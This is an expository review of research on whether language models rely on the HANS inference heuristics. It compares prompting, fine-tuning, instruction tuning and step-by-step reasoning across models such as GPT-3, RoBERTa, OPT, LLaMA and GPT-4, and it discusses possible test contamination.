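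The 70.2% is not directly comparable with GPT-3's 75.3%, because Smith and colleagues took their demonstrations from HANS's own training set. They left out any that used the same construction as the question, but a prompt could still contain a pair with complete overlap and the answer "not entailed". Such a pair is direct evidence against the heuristic, which MNLI demonstrations almost never provide. BERT also improved greatly when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to its training data. The 70.2% is therefore better evidence of what a large model can do with a helpful prompt than of how it behaves with ordinary NLI examples. Smith and colleagues also found that the type of demonstration and the mix of labels changed the results, and they raised accuracy to 78.6% by correcting for the model's bias.

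The model's general NLI ability is also unclear. On ANLI, a three-label dataset built from pairs that existing models misclassified, it scored 39.6% with several demonstrations, not far above guessing.

### Shared words and copied phrases

Accuracy differs greatly between the three heuristics, which the overall scores do not show. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both models. Each Megatron-Turing figure is the average of the scores that Smith and colleagues report for five individual constructions, using 32 demonstrations and a correction for the model's bias towards one answer.

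| Pairs targeting | GPT-3, entailed | GPT-3, not entailed | Megatron-Turing, entailed | Megatron-Turing, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 | 63.8 | 97.5 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 60.9 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 |

GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing nearly always reject a false hypothesis that rearranges the premise's words, so they show little or no use of the plain overlap heuristic. Megatron-Turing scored 97.5% on pairs that swap subject and object, compared with 0% for BERT. But both models do much worse when the false hypothesis appears word for word in the premise. If all its replies were valid labels, GPT-3 wrongly accepted 3% of the false overlap hypotheses, 46% of the subsequence ones and 58% of the constituent ones.

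The groups differ mainly in whether the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the pattern looks like a weaker form of the subsequence heuristic. A general leaning towards "entailment" doesn't explain it, since that would affect all three groups. Neither does the number of shared words, because overlap is complete throughout HANS.

Difficulty could still explain some of the errors. Many false constituent pairs depend on one small word that a model may overlook, such as the "if" in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist". This is hard to rule out for GPT-3, because its accuracy on entailed pairs is about the same in all three groups. The evidence for a preference for copied phrases is stronger for Megatron-Turing, which accepts more of the false hypotheses when they are copied and rejects more of the true ones when they are not.

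On sentences with "and", Megatron-Turing accepted valid hypotheses more often when they copied an unbroken part of the premise. "The secretary and the lawyers called the president" obviously entails "The secretary called the president", but the model accepted pairs like this, where the hypothesis skips words, only 45.6% of the time. It accepted 54.6% when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words ("The student called the judge", from a sentence about the artist and the student) and 72.4% when it was a whole clause. The model's worst score, 26.2%, is more forgivable because it was on pairs that people also misread, such as "The professors heard the artist performed" and "The professors heard the artist".

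Si and colleagues think the remaining gaps most likely come from pretraining. That seems right, at least by elimination. GPT-3 wasn't fine-tuned on MNLI, and the demonstrations are an unlikely source because random MNLI examples so rarely include a pair with complete overlap. The gap was still there in GPT-4, which did much worse on false subsequence hypotheses than on false overlap ones in tests by Yuan and colleagues.

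### One model before and after fine-tuning

A fairer test of Brown and colleagues' argument would compare one model with and without training on NLI data. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) did this with RoBERTa-large in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They used a hybrid of prompting and fine-tuning. Papers often call the resulting models "prompt-based", which makes the method easy to confuse with ordinary prompting. The method places the premise and hypothesis in a template with a blank between them, and the model fills the blank with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The model can do this without any training, and this is called zero-shot prompting. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the right word more probable. Standard fine-tuning also adds a new classifier with random starting weights.

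Utama and colleagues trained models on 16 to 512 MNLI examples per label, using five random samples of each size. The table gives median accuracy in per cent for the untrained model and for models trained on 512 examples per label.

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Template, no fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| Template, fine-tuned | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| Template, fine-tuned with a penalty on weight changes | 82.7 | 60.2 |
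| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 | 52.6 |

Training made the model much better at MNLI but worse at HANS. The decline was steepest on the lexical overlap pairs, where accuracy reached 100% for entailed pairs but fell below 10% for non-entailed ones. Three other templates gave similar results, with HANS accuracy falling from 61–62% to 53–56% after training.

Some of the model's apparent resistance to the shortcut before fine-tuning may be label bias. For HANS, Utama and colleagues added the probabilities of "maybe" and "no", which favours non-entailment. But a constant bias toward one label can't produce a score of 62.6% on a balanced test, so the model had some ability to tell the pairs apart, and fine-tuning reduced it.

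They treat this as a case of forgetting, in which training on a small dataset overwrites something useful from pretraining. To limit the damage, they added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_task is the usual training loss, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor α grows during training, so the penalty matters most at the start. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. Freezing the lowest 18 of the model's 24 layers preserved slightly more accuracy on HANS (61.6%), but MNLI accuracy reached only 76.5%.

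Very little training can be enough to produce the heuristic. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned the same model with the same kind of template on just 16 MNLI examples per label. On HANS, it got 98.7% of the entailed pairs right, where the surface cue gives the correct answer, but only 7.4% of the non-entailed pairs. It scored 66.7% on MNLI, so it wasn't answering "entailment" to everything. After training on 16 SNLI examples per label instead, the HANS figures were 91.3% and 31.7%, with large differences between runs.

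Kavumba and colleagues then shuffled the words within the HANS sentences. The MNLI-trained model's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 92.3% on entailed overlap pairs and from 9.3% to 6.8% on non-entailed ones. Its answers stayed nearly the same, so it can't have been relying much on who did what to whom.

They also split MNLI by whether a model could guess the label from the hypothesis alone. The fine-tuned model scored 69.5% on the pairs whose label could be guessed this way and 38.6% on the rest. This split is doubtful because their hypothesis-only model scored 90.1% on MNLI, while earlier studies got about 55%. RoBERTa normally scores 90% when given both sentences, so the premises may have been included in the training by mistake. If so, the split only separates easy pairs from hard ones. On SNLI, their hypothesis-only model scored 71.9%, in line with earlier work, and the fine-tuned model's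 gap was smaller (82.2% against 67.1%).

Kavumba and colleagues' results concern what happens when the weights change, so despite the paper's title, they are not evidence against prompting with fixed weights. Together with the untrained model's 62.6%, they support Brown and colleagues' argument, but only for one fairly small encoder and for training on a small part of MNLI.

### Fine-tuned models that lose the heuristic

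The result can be very different with more data and longer training. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned encoders on all of MNLI and tested them on the HANS lexical overlap pairs after one and six passes through the data. The table gives medians of six runs in per cent, and the last column is the mean of the two accuracies.

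| Model | Passes | Entailed | Not entailed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

RoBERTa-large averages 96.0%, while GPT-3 with MNLI demonstrations averages 92.4% on the same kind of pair. An ordinary fine-tuned encoder can therefore match GPT-3 on the pairs where GPT-3 does best, even though GPT-3 has about 500 times as many weights by Mosbach and colleagues' count. MNLI accuracy barely reflects the improvement from further fine-tuning. Between the first and sixth training passes, RoBERTa-base gained only 1.2 points on MNLI but 67 points on non-entailed overlap pairs.

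Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic as accuracy on entailed pairs minus accuracy on non-entailed pairs. For BERT-base, this difference shrinks from 93.7 to 18.5 points, and they count it among the models that abandon the heuristic with longer training. But its mean accuracy across the two kinds of pairs hardly changes. BERT-base mostly just answers "entailment" less often, and it remains almost unable to tell the pairs apart. The RoBERTa models do get better at distinguishing them.

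The benefit of longer training seems to conflict with what Utama and colleagues found, since extra passes didn't help their models. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic are so rare in MNLI that a sample of 512 examples per label contains only about one on average, and repeating the sample adds no new ones. A model trained on all of MNLI encounters every such pair on each pass and may eventually learn from them.

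Larger models may be better at learning from such rare cases. To test this, Bandel and colleagues sorted 3,000 new sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them. RoBERTa-large's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8% lower than RoBERTa-base's on the probable sentences and 33% lower on the improbable ones. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because unusual sentences are not the same as counterexamples to a heuristic.

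In more recent experiments, BERT still learns the heuristic from short fine-tuning. Ravuru and Srivastava's model scored 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. Longer fine-tuning also still helps, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that more than ten passes significantly improve BERT's HANS results. Paraphrases remain harder, and the best encoder that Bandel and colleagues tested on PAWS scored 56.6%, which is lower than always answering "not a paraphrase" would score.

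### The same models with the same number of examples

The comparisons between GPT-3 and encoders all change the model and the amount of data along with the method. Mosbach and colleagues removed these differences by giving each model the same 16 examples, either as demonstrations in a prompt or as training data for fine-tuning through a template. They used seven OPT language models, which differ only in size, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, and repeated the comparison with ten different sets of examples.

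The examples came from MNLI without its neutral pairs, or from RTE, a smaller entailment dataset with two labels. The challenge test was HANS's lexical overlap subset. With MNLI examples, prompting the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 56.7% on HANS. Only four of the ten sets of demonstrations gave good HANS results, and the best score was 72.3%. Prompted smaller models stayed close to 50% on HANS.

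Fine-tuning also requires choosing when to stop. Mosbach and colleagues compared several rules, including keeping the version most accurate on the original dataset (MNLI or RTE) and keeping the one most accurate on HANS. The table shows fine-tuning's lead over prompting on HANS, in percentage points, for models of the same size.

| Model size | MNLI, chosen on MNLI | MNLI, chosen on HANS | RTE, chosen on RTE | RTE, chosen on HANS |
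|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6.7 billion | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 13 billion | 8 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| 30 billion | 0 | 10 | −2 | 6 |

Prompting has no clear advantage at any model size. The differences are small for the smallest models because both methods perform near chance. Fine-tuning is ahead at the middle sizes, and at 30 billion parameters, which method is ahead depends on the stopping rule.

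Choosing the fine-tuned version by its HANS score gives fine-tuning an unfair advantage, because it uses the answers to the test. Mosbach and colleagues reply that 50 HANS examples are enough to pick a good version, which makes this way of choosing fairly practical. But someone with 50 HANS examples could also put a few of them in the prompt, as Smith and colleagues did. It is fairer to compare prompting with the versions chosen on the original dataset, and in that comparison the two methods tie at the largest model size.

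The drop in score from MNLI to HANS can be a misleading measure of robustness. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model scored about 6 points lower than the prompted one on MNLI, but the two tied on HANS. The fine-tuned model therefore had the smaller drop, so it would look more robust by the same measure that made GPT-3 look robust.

Mosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, another family of models, where fine-tuning on RTE scored 0 to 8 points higher than prompting at equal model size. Fine-tuning also gained more from extra data. In larger OPT models, HANS accuracy rose as data was added, but in the smallest models, more data improved only the score on the original task, as in Utama and colleagues' experiments.

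The comparison reports total accuracy without separating the labels, so some of the differences could come from models favoring one label. It also leaves out the subsequence and constituent pairs, because early trials gave similar trends on all parts of HANS. That may hold for OPT, but GPT-3 scored very differently on those pairs, which are where a prompted model most needs testing.

### What survives of the claim

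Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns fine-tuning. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI, then continued training it on NLI pairs that another copy of the model had written. About 92% of the generated pairs with complete overlap were entailments, compared with 90% in MNLI, so the model had roughly reproduced the skew of its training data. Further training on these pairs didn't consistently make HANS results worse. But when they selected the generated pairs so that every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero. A much larger model than BERT can therefore still learn the heuristic if the data contain no counterexamples.

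Something similar happens outside NLI. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical cases, some of which included a suggested diagnosis that was right 70% of the time. The model then scored 65.8% on cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on cases with a wrong one. Without scores from before the training, it isn't clear how much of this gap the fine-tuning caused.

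A newer study, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), found that models could generalise more flexibly from new information given in the prompt than from matched data used for fine-tuning. It tested whether models could draw conclusions from new facts, such as reversing a relation, rather than whether they could ignore a misleading cue, so it doesn't contradict Mosbach and colleagues. A matched comparison on all of HANS with current models still seems to be missing.

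The mechanism Brown and colleagues propose holds up. Fine-tuning on a small or skewed sample can teach a model the overlap heuristic, and a prompted model with fixed weights doesn't pick it up that way. But prompted models aren't necessarily more robust in general. RoBERTa-large largely lost the heuristic through more training on the same dataset, while prompting didn't improve GPT-2 or most OPT models on HANS. The model and its pretraining seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method. Even the strongest prompted models of 2022 still accepted many false hypotheses that appeared word for word in the premise, and keeping the weights fixed can't remove a tendency the model had before it was prompted.

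## Instruction-tuned models and reasoning before the answer

The strongest prompted models of 2022, code-davinci-002 and Megatron-Turing, had learned only to predict text, and they answered HANS questions straight away. Developers have since tuned most language models in use today to follow instructions, and these models often write out some reasoning, called a chain-of-thought, before they answer.

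Neither instruction tuning nor reasoning before the answer has a consistent effect on HANS performance. Mueller and colleagues concluded that written reasoning makes models rely more on the heuristics, while Yuan and colleagues concluded that it makes them rely less. Much of the disagreement comes from the prompts and from judging models by accuracy on one label. When both labels count equally, reasoning makes little difference to GPT-4's accuracy in either study.

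### Ten models with and without written reasoning

Mueller and colleagues gave each model eight MNLI demonstrations, then a HANS premise and a yes-or-no question made up of "Is it definitely true that" and the hypothesis. They used 100 pairs for each combination of heuristic and label, 600 in all. Each figure in the table below comes from 300 pairs and has a margin of error of up to about six points.

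In the other version of the prompt, each demonstration also contained a short grammatical analysis that the researchers wrote by hand. For a pair about regulations that reduce emissions, the analysis labels "regulations" as the agent and "emissions" as the object in both sentences, then gives the answer "Yes". The model had to write a similar analysis of the HANS pair before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

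| Model | Tuning after pretraining | Direct, entailed | Direct, not entailed | With reasoning, entailed | With reasoning, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | Instructions | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| code-davinci-002 | None | 92 | 81 | 97 | 59 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instructions | 72 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
| text-davinci-003 | Human feedback | 97 | 70 | 100 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unpublished | 82 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
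| GPT-4 | Unpublished | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| PaLM | None | 98 | 60 | 99 | 55 |
| Flan-PaLM | Instructions | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | None | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | Instructions | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

When they answer directly, all ten models tell the two kinds of pair apart to some degree. Their errors follow the same pattern as GPT-3's in 2022. On average, they reject 93% of false lexical overlap hypotheses, but only 58% of false subsequence hypotheses and 48% of false constituent hypotheses.

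With reasoning, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs falls for eight of the ten models. Mueller and colleagues therefore concluded that reasoning can strengthen the heuristics, but the eight cases differ a lot. For GPT-4 and PaLM, accuracy falls by only five or six points, which could be chance. Text-davinci-002 loses 34 points on non-entailed pairs but gains 25 on entailed ones, so the change is mostly an increase in "yes" answers. Text-davinci-001 reaches 99% on entailed pairs and 2% on non-entailed ones, which could come from the heuristics or from a constant "yes". The results for this prompt include no low-overlap pairs, which would be needed to tell the two apart.

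GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores of 8% and 9% can't come from a heuristic, because relying on one more heavily would raise its score on entailed pairs toward 100%, and that score fell from 82% to 8%. The likely cause is unusable replies, so the model's drop on non-entailed pairs is no evidence about the heuristics either.

The content of the hand-written analyses may explain much of the decline in the other models. The analyses compare the grammatical roles of words in the two sentences, which works well for catching a swap such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". But it doesn't help with "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept", because the actor is the subject of "slept" in both sentences. The answer depends on the word "if", which a comparison of roles doesn't cover. Subsequence pairs should fall in between, since the method catches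 some (in "The lawyer by the actor ran", the lawyer is the one who ran) and misses others.

The results fit this quite well. Leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-001, average accuracy on non-entailed pairs changes as follows:

| Pairs targeting | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 94 |
| Subsequence | 60 | 52 |
| Constituent | 48 | 24 |

The reasoning halved accuracy where it addressed the wrong question and did little harm elsewhere. This suggests that the problem was this particular kind of reasoning, and that analyses of whether the premise asserts the clause might have worked much better.

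The models may also have analysed the sentences wrongly. In the sample output that Mueller and colleagues print, the model misidentifies the actor as the subject of "The lawyer advised the actor" and also gives the wrong answer. They didn't score the analyses on HANS, but did on two other tasks, turning statements into questions and changing the tense of verbs. On those tasks, models that reasoned more accurately also tended to give answers that matched their reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to do better on unfamiliar sentences (0.71). These correlations across models don't show that better reasoning caused better answers.

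### What instruction tuning may have taught

PaLM and Flan-PaLM come close to a controlled comparison of the effect of instruction tuning. Both have 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training on instructions. Mueller and colleagues estimate that this further training used about 0.3% as much text as the original training. When the models answer without reasoning first, PaLM gets 60% of the non-entailed pairs right and Flan-PaLM gets 39%.

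The tuning data could well be responsible. Google's public FLAN collection, from which Flan-PaLM takes its name, includes SNLI and MNLI among many other tasks. A model tuned on it has therefore trained on the same skewed NLI pairs from which BERT learned the heuristic.

It's less clear that tuning damaged PaLM's ability to tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. PaLM already accepted 98% of the entailed pairs, so if tuning only made it more likely to answer "yes", it would lose points on the non-entailed pairs and have almost nothing to gain on the others. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs falls by 19 points for lexical overlap, 21 for subsequence and 24 for constituent, which looks more like a general shift toward "yes" than the effect of one heuristic. Flan-PaLM also gets 96% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right when it writes an analysis first, compared with 78% when it answers directly,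 so it evidently still had the ability but didn't always apply it.

Tuning had the opposite effect on OpenAI's models. Text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned version of code-davinci-002, rejects more hypotheses of both kinds, so accuracy rises from 81% to 91% on non-entailed pairs and falls from 92% to 72% on entailed ones. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further with human feedback, answers "yes" more often than text-davinci-002. Mueller and colleagues suspect that human feedback harms generalisation, though they call this preliminary and base it mainly on their other tasks. The HANS results give little support to this idea, because text-davinci-003 averages 83.5% across the two kinds of pair and text-davinci-002 averages 81.5%.

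OpenAI hasn't published its tuning data, so nobody outside the company can check whether its models were trained on NLI pairs. Flan-PaLM's tuning data does include NLI datasets, but they are only one part of a large mixture. To find out what they contribute, someone would have to tune the same model twice, once with them and once without.

### Six shortcuts and four kinds of prompt

Yuan and colleagues put together a broader collection of tests, called Shortcut Suite. Three of its six tests use the HANS heuristics, with 3,000 pairs for each. The other three take the same 3,000 MNLI pairs and change their wording in ways that shouldn't affect the label:

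- Negation adds a statement such as "and green is not red" to the end of the hypothesis.
- Position adds a phrase such as "and red is red", five times over, at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis.
- Style rewrites the premise in the language of the Bible.

There were four kinds of prompt. One contained only the question, and another added three MNLI demonstrations. A third told the model to think step by step, and the fourth combined that instruction with three demonstrations whose analyses GPT-4 had written. All four asked for one of MNLI's three labels.

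GPT-4 had the best results overall. Its accuracy on entailed HANS pairs was at least 91% in every case, so for the three HANS tests the table shows accuracy (%) on non-entailed pairs only.

| Prompt | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Demonstrations | 83.9 | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 49.7 | 69.7 | 72.0 |
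| Step by step | 81.3 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 94.0 | 58.3 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 83.0 | 100.0 | 66.0 | 88.0 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 70.3 |

GPT-4 makes almost no errors on the overlap pairs and does fairly well on the constituent pairs, but it is clearly weak on the subsequence pairs, and reasoning step by step makes this weakness worse. Its errors may be concentrated in a few constructions rather than reflect a weak general tendency to follow the subsequence heuristic. HANS has five constructions for each combination of heuristic and label, so a model that handled three perfectly and failed the other two completely would score 60%.

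One likely source of error is sentences in which a noun first looks like the object of one verb but is actually the subject of another, as in "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor". Yuan and colleagues print a step-by-step answer for this example that includes the inference "The judge knew the lawyer". People also misread sentences of this type. Crowdworkers in the original HANS study got 77% of the non-entailed pairs right, while GPT-4 averages between 84% and 88% across the three heuristics, depending on the prompt.

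The negation result looks like the old annotation artifact, in which "no" and "never" are associated with the contradiction label. GPT-4 loses 31 points when the hypothesis ends in a negative statement meant to leave the label unchanged, and Yuan and colleagues found that it answered "contradiction" more often. But it also loses 18 points on the position test, where the added phrases contain no negation, so some of the loss on the negation test is probably a reaction to strange text. One of the six added statements, "and history never change", isn't a tautology, so it could legitimately change the label.

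The style test is harder to interpret. A program rewrote the premises, and if it changed the meaning of some, their original labels no longer apply. A 16-point drop could come from a shortcut, wrong labels or the difficulty of archaic English.

### Whether larger models rely more on shortcuts

Yuan and colleagues report that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer without reasoning. They base this mainly on the LLaMA2-Chat family. The table gives their results in per cent, averaged over the three HANS heuristics.

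| Model | Question only, entailed | Question only, not entailed | Demonstrations, entailed | Demonstrations, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 70.1 | 37.3 | 58.6 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 98.2 | 16.3 | 92.4 | 24.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 68.8 | 43.1 | 99.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 94.0 | 87.5 |

The larger LLaMA2 models get more of the non-entailed pairs wrong when the prompt includes demonstrations. Without demonstrations, there is no such trend, and the 70-billion-parameter model does best of the three. The models differ mostly in how readily they answer "entailment". If the two labels count equally, all three score between 51% and 58% with either prompt, so none does much better than guessing.

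GPT-4 is a counterexample to the general claim that larger models use more shortcuts. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but it is presumably much larger than LLaMA2-Chat-7B, and it does far better on both labels. The two models also differ in training data and tuning, so this comparison doesn't show that size helps.

Results from the newer LLaMA3 models give the claim some support. Without demonstrations or reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter version averages 49% on non-entailed pairs and the 8-billion-parameter version 59%. The larger model does better on entailed pairs, so both average about 71% overall. But on the constituent pairs alone, the larger model gets 84% of the entailed pairs and only 11% of the non-entailed pairs right, which together is slightly worse than guessing. The smaller one gets 79% and 40%. The larger model therefore seems worse on this heuristic, even though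 it scores 12 points higher on MNLI.

Demonstrations also seem to hurt in these results when they come from a different dataset than the test pairs. With no demonstrations, GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 65% on entailed HANS pairs and 61% on non-entailed ones. With three MNLI demonstrations, it averages 94% and 24%. When Yuan and colleagues took the demonstrations from the same dataset as the test pairs, it averaged 83% and 61%. They describe this as still worse than using no demonstrations, but that is true only of some individual columns. Across both labels, the matching demonstrations gave the best result of the three.

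### Why the two studies disagree about reasoning

Yuan and colleagues support their conclusion about reasoning with examples such as LLaMA2-Chat-13B. When the model reasons step by step, its accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs rises from 0.8% to 41.7%, which they report as an improvement of 40.9 points. But its accuracy on the entailed constituent pairs falls from 95.9% to 53.9%, so the average of the two goes from 48.4% to 47.8%. The model no longer answers "entailment" for nearly every pair, but it is no better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart.

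The other models' results follow a similar pattern but are less extreme. The table shows average percentages across the three heuristics for prompts without demonstrations.

| Model | Direct, entailed | Direct, not entailed | Direct, mean | Step by step, entailed | Step by step, not entailed | Step by step, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 85.1 | 90.6 |
| Gemini-Pro | 82.6 | 64.5 | 73.6 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
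| Mistral-7B | 53.5 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 77.1 | 72.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 65.2 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 98.2 | 16.3 | 57.3 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 68.8 | 43.1 | 56.0 | 72.0 | 46.6 | 59.3 |

Mistral-7B clearly benefits from reasoning before the answer, while Gemini-Pro gets worse. The mean score across all eight models rises by only about one point. With demonstrations, it rises by 0.2 points, although individual models' scores again rise or fall a lot. These results don't show that reasoning generally reduces reliance on the HANS heuristics.

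The evidence that reasoning reduces shortcut use is a little stronger on the three tests built from MNLI. Thinking step by step raises average accuracy by 5.9 points on the negation test, 5.3 on position and 4.3 on style. But it also raises accuracy on the unaltered MNLI pairs by 5.0 points, so the average gap between MNLI and these tests stays about the same. The gap narrows for the two strongest models. On the negation test, GPT-4's loss relative to MNLI shrinks from 31 to 23 points and Gemini-Pro's from 23 to 8, so reasoning probably helps them ignore the added text.

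The two studies have few models in common, and the results for those models make the disagreement look smaller. With reasoning, GPT-4's mean falls by three points in one study and stays within a point in the other. Mueller and colleagues tested the plain version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, while Yuan and colleagues tested the chat version. With demonstrations and reasoning, the two versions get 51% and 53% of the non-entailed pairs right, respectively. Without reasoning, the plain model gets 68% and the chat version 3%, so reasoning seems to increase use of the heuristic in the plain model and reduce it in the chat version.

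Several differences in design could account for the rest:

| | Mueller and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hand-written comparison of grammatical roles | "Let's think step by step", or analyses by GPT-4 |
| Demonstrations | Eight from MNLI | None or three from MNLI |
| Answers | Yes or no to "definitely true" | Entailment, neutral or contradiction |
| Models | Three with no tuning after pretraining, five with tuning, two with unpublished tuning | Chat and instruction-following models |

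The form of the reasoning is the most likely explanation for the difference. The hand-written analyses compared roles, which does not help with non-entailed constituent pairs, and they halved accuracy on those pairs. Models that think step by step can mention the "if" or "unless", and in Yuan and colleagues' study average accuracy on those pairs rose from 40% to 47%.

The labels probably matter as well, because a model that has to answer yes or no can't choose "neutral" when it is unsure. If reasoning makes a model less confident and three labels are available, it can move from "entailment" to "neutral", which HANS counts as a correct rejection. LLaMA2-Chat-13B may have done this, since it got more non-entailed pairs right and fewer entailed ones. Separating these explanations would require testing the same models on each kind of reasoning with each set of labels.

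Yuan and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the reasoning, but their consistency measure is seriously flawed because it can reject correct explanations. An explanation passed only if an NLI classifier found no two steps that contradicted each other. On the non-entailed overlap pairs, GPT-4 got every answer right, yet only 11.3% of its explanations passed. A correct explanation of why a hypothesis is false will normally restate both the premise and the hypothesis, which may well contradict each other, so the low score is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was sound.

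### Whether models have seen the test

HANS has been online since 2019, so a model could do well on it because it saw the answers in training. Such exposure would matter a lot, since training on a modest number of HANS-like pairs brought BERT close to 100% accuracy on HANS.

The most direct evidence comes from Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*. They trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, so they could search the full training text. For each test pair, they computed the share of its tokens that fell within a run of eight tokens also found in the training text. They then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the pairs that counted as clean:

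estimated gain = accuracy on all pairs − accuracy on clean pairs

The overlap analysis found little or no overlap between HANS and the training text. It flagged large parts of SNLI and MNLI, but the estimated gain from overlap was close to zero there too. The premises of those datasets come from public sources, so a model can easily have seen a premise without seeing the hypothesis or label.

This is reassuring about ordinary web text, but the search covered only two models and one training mixture. It could miss the HANS sentences that are shorter than eight tokens, although it should have caught the longer ones if the dataset had been in the training data. It also didn't cover instruction tuning, where a developer would be most likely to include labelled NLI data on purpose.

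There is hardly any evidence about whether commercial models saw the test data in training. Mueller and colleagues asked the GPT models whether they had seen the data for the sentence-transformation tasks, and none answered yes. Google's chatbot Bard, which wasn't one of the ten models, answered that it had seen datasets like HANS. A chatbot's account of its own training data isn't reliable, so these answers are weak evidence.

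GPT-4 was probably not trained thoroughly on HANS, because it scored only 61% to 74% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs. The dataset has the same number of pairs for each of its three heuristics, so a model that had learned HANS from labelled examples should do well on all three. GPT-4 may still have seen some of the dataset, which could have raised some of its other scores.

### Scores for newer models

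GPT-4o, released in 2024, seems to be the newest prompted model with a published HANS score. *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, the 2025 study that also retrained BERT, reports that the model scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without demonstrations, with a similar result when given five. The study gives one HANS figure for both labels, so the errors could in principle be on examples with either label.

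Another experiment in the same study suggests that many of GPT-4o's errors on HANS were false hypotheses that it accepted. The researchers added to the prompt an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence, which is a graph of who did what to whom. This made GPT-4o reject hypotheses more often, and its HANS score rose to 87%. HANS is balanced, so extra rejections raise the score only if they fall mostly on false hypotheses. On MNLI, the extra rejections lowered the score from 91% to 75%. The researchers think the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording and don't improve the model's grasp of meaning.

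Madaan and colleagues tested six open-weight models without instruction tuning, including Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All did poorly on HANS without demonstrations and much better with even one, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The demonstrations apparently came from HANS itself, so these results show what the models can do with a relevant example rather than how they behave with ordinary NLI pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained themselves never rose above chance on HANS during its 2 trillion tokens of training.

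Newer scores are scarce because developers, who used to report NLI results for every new model, have largely stopped doing so, according to Madaan and colleagues. None of the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 seems to have a published score on HANS. These models are trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which is different from asking an older model to think step by step, so GPT-4o's 82% shouldn't be used to estimate their scores.

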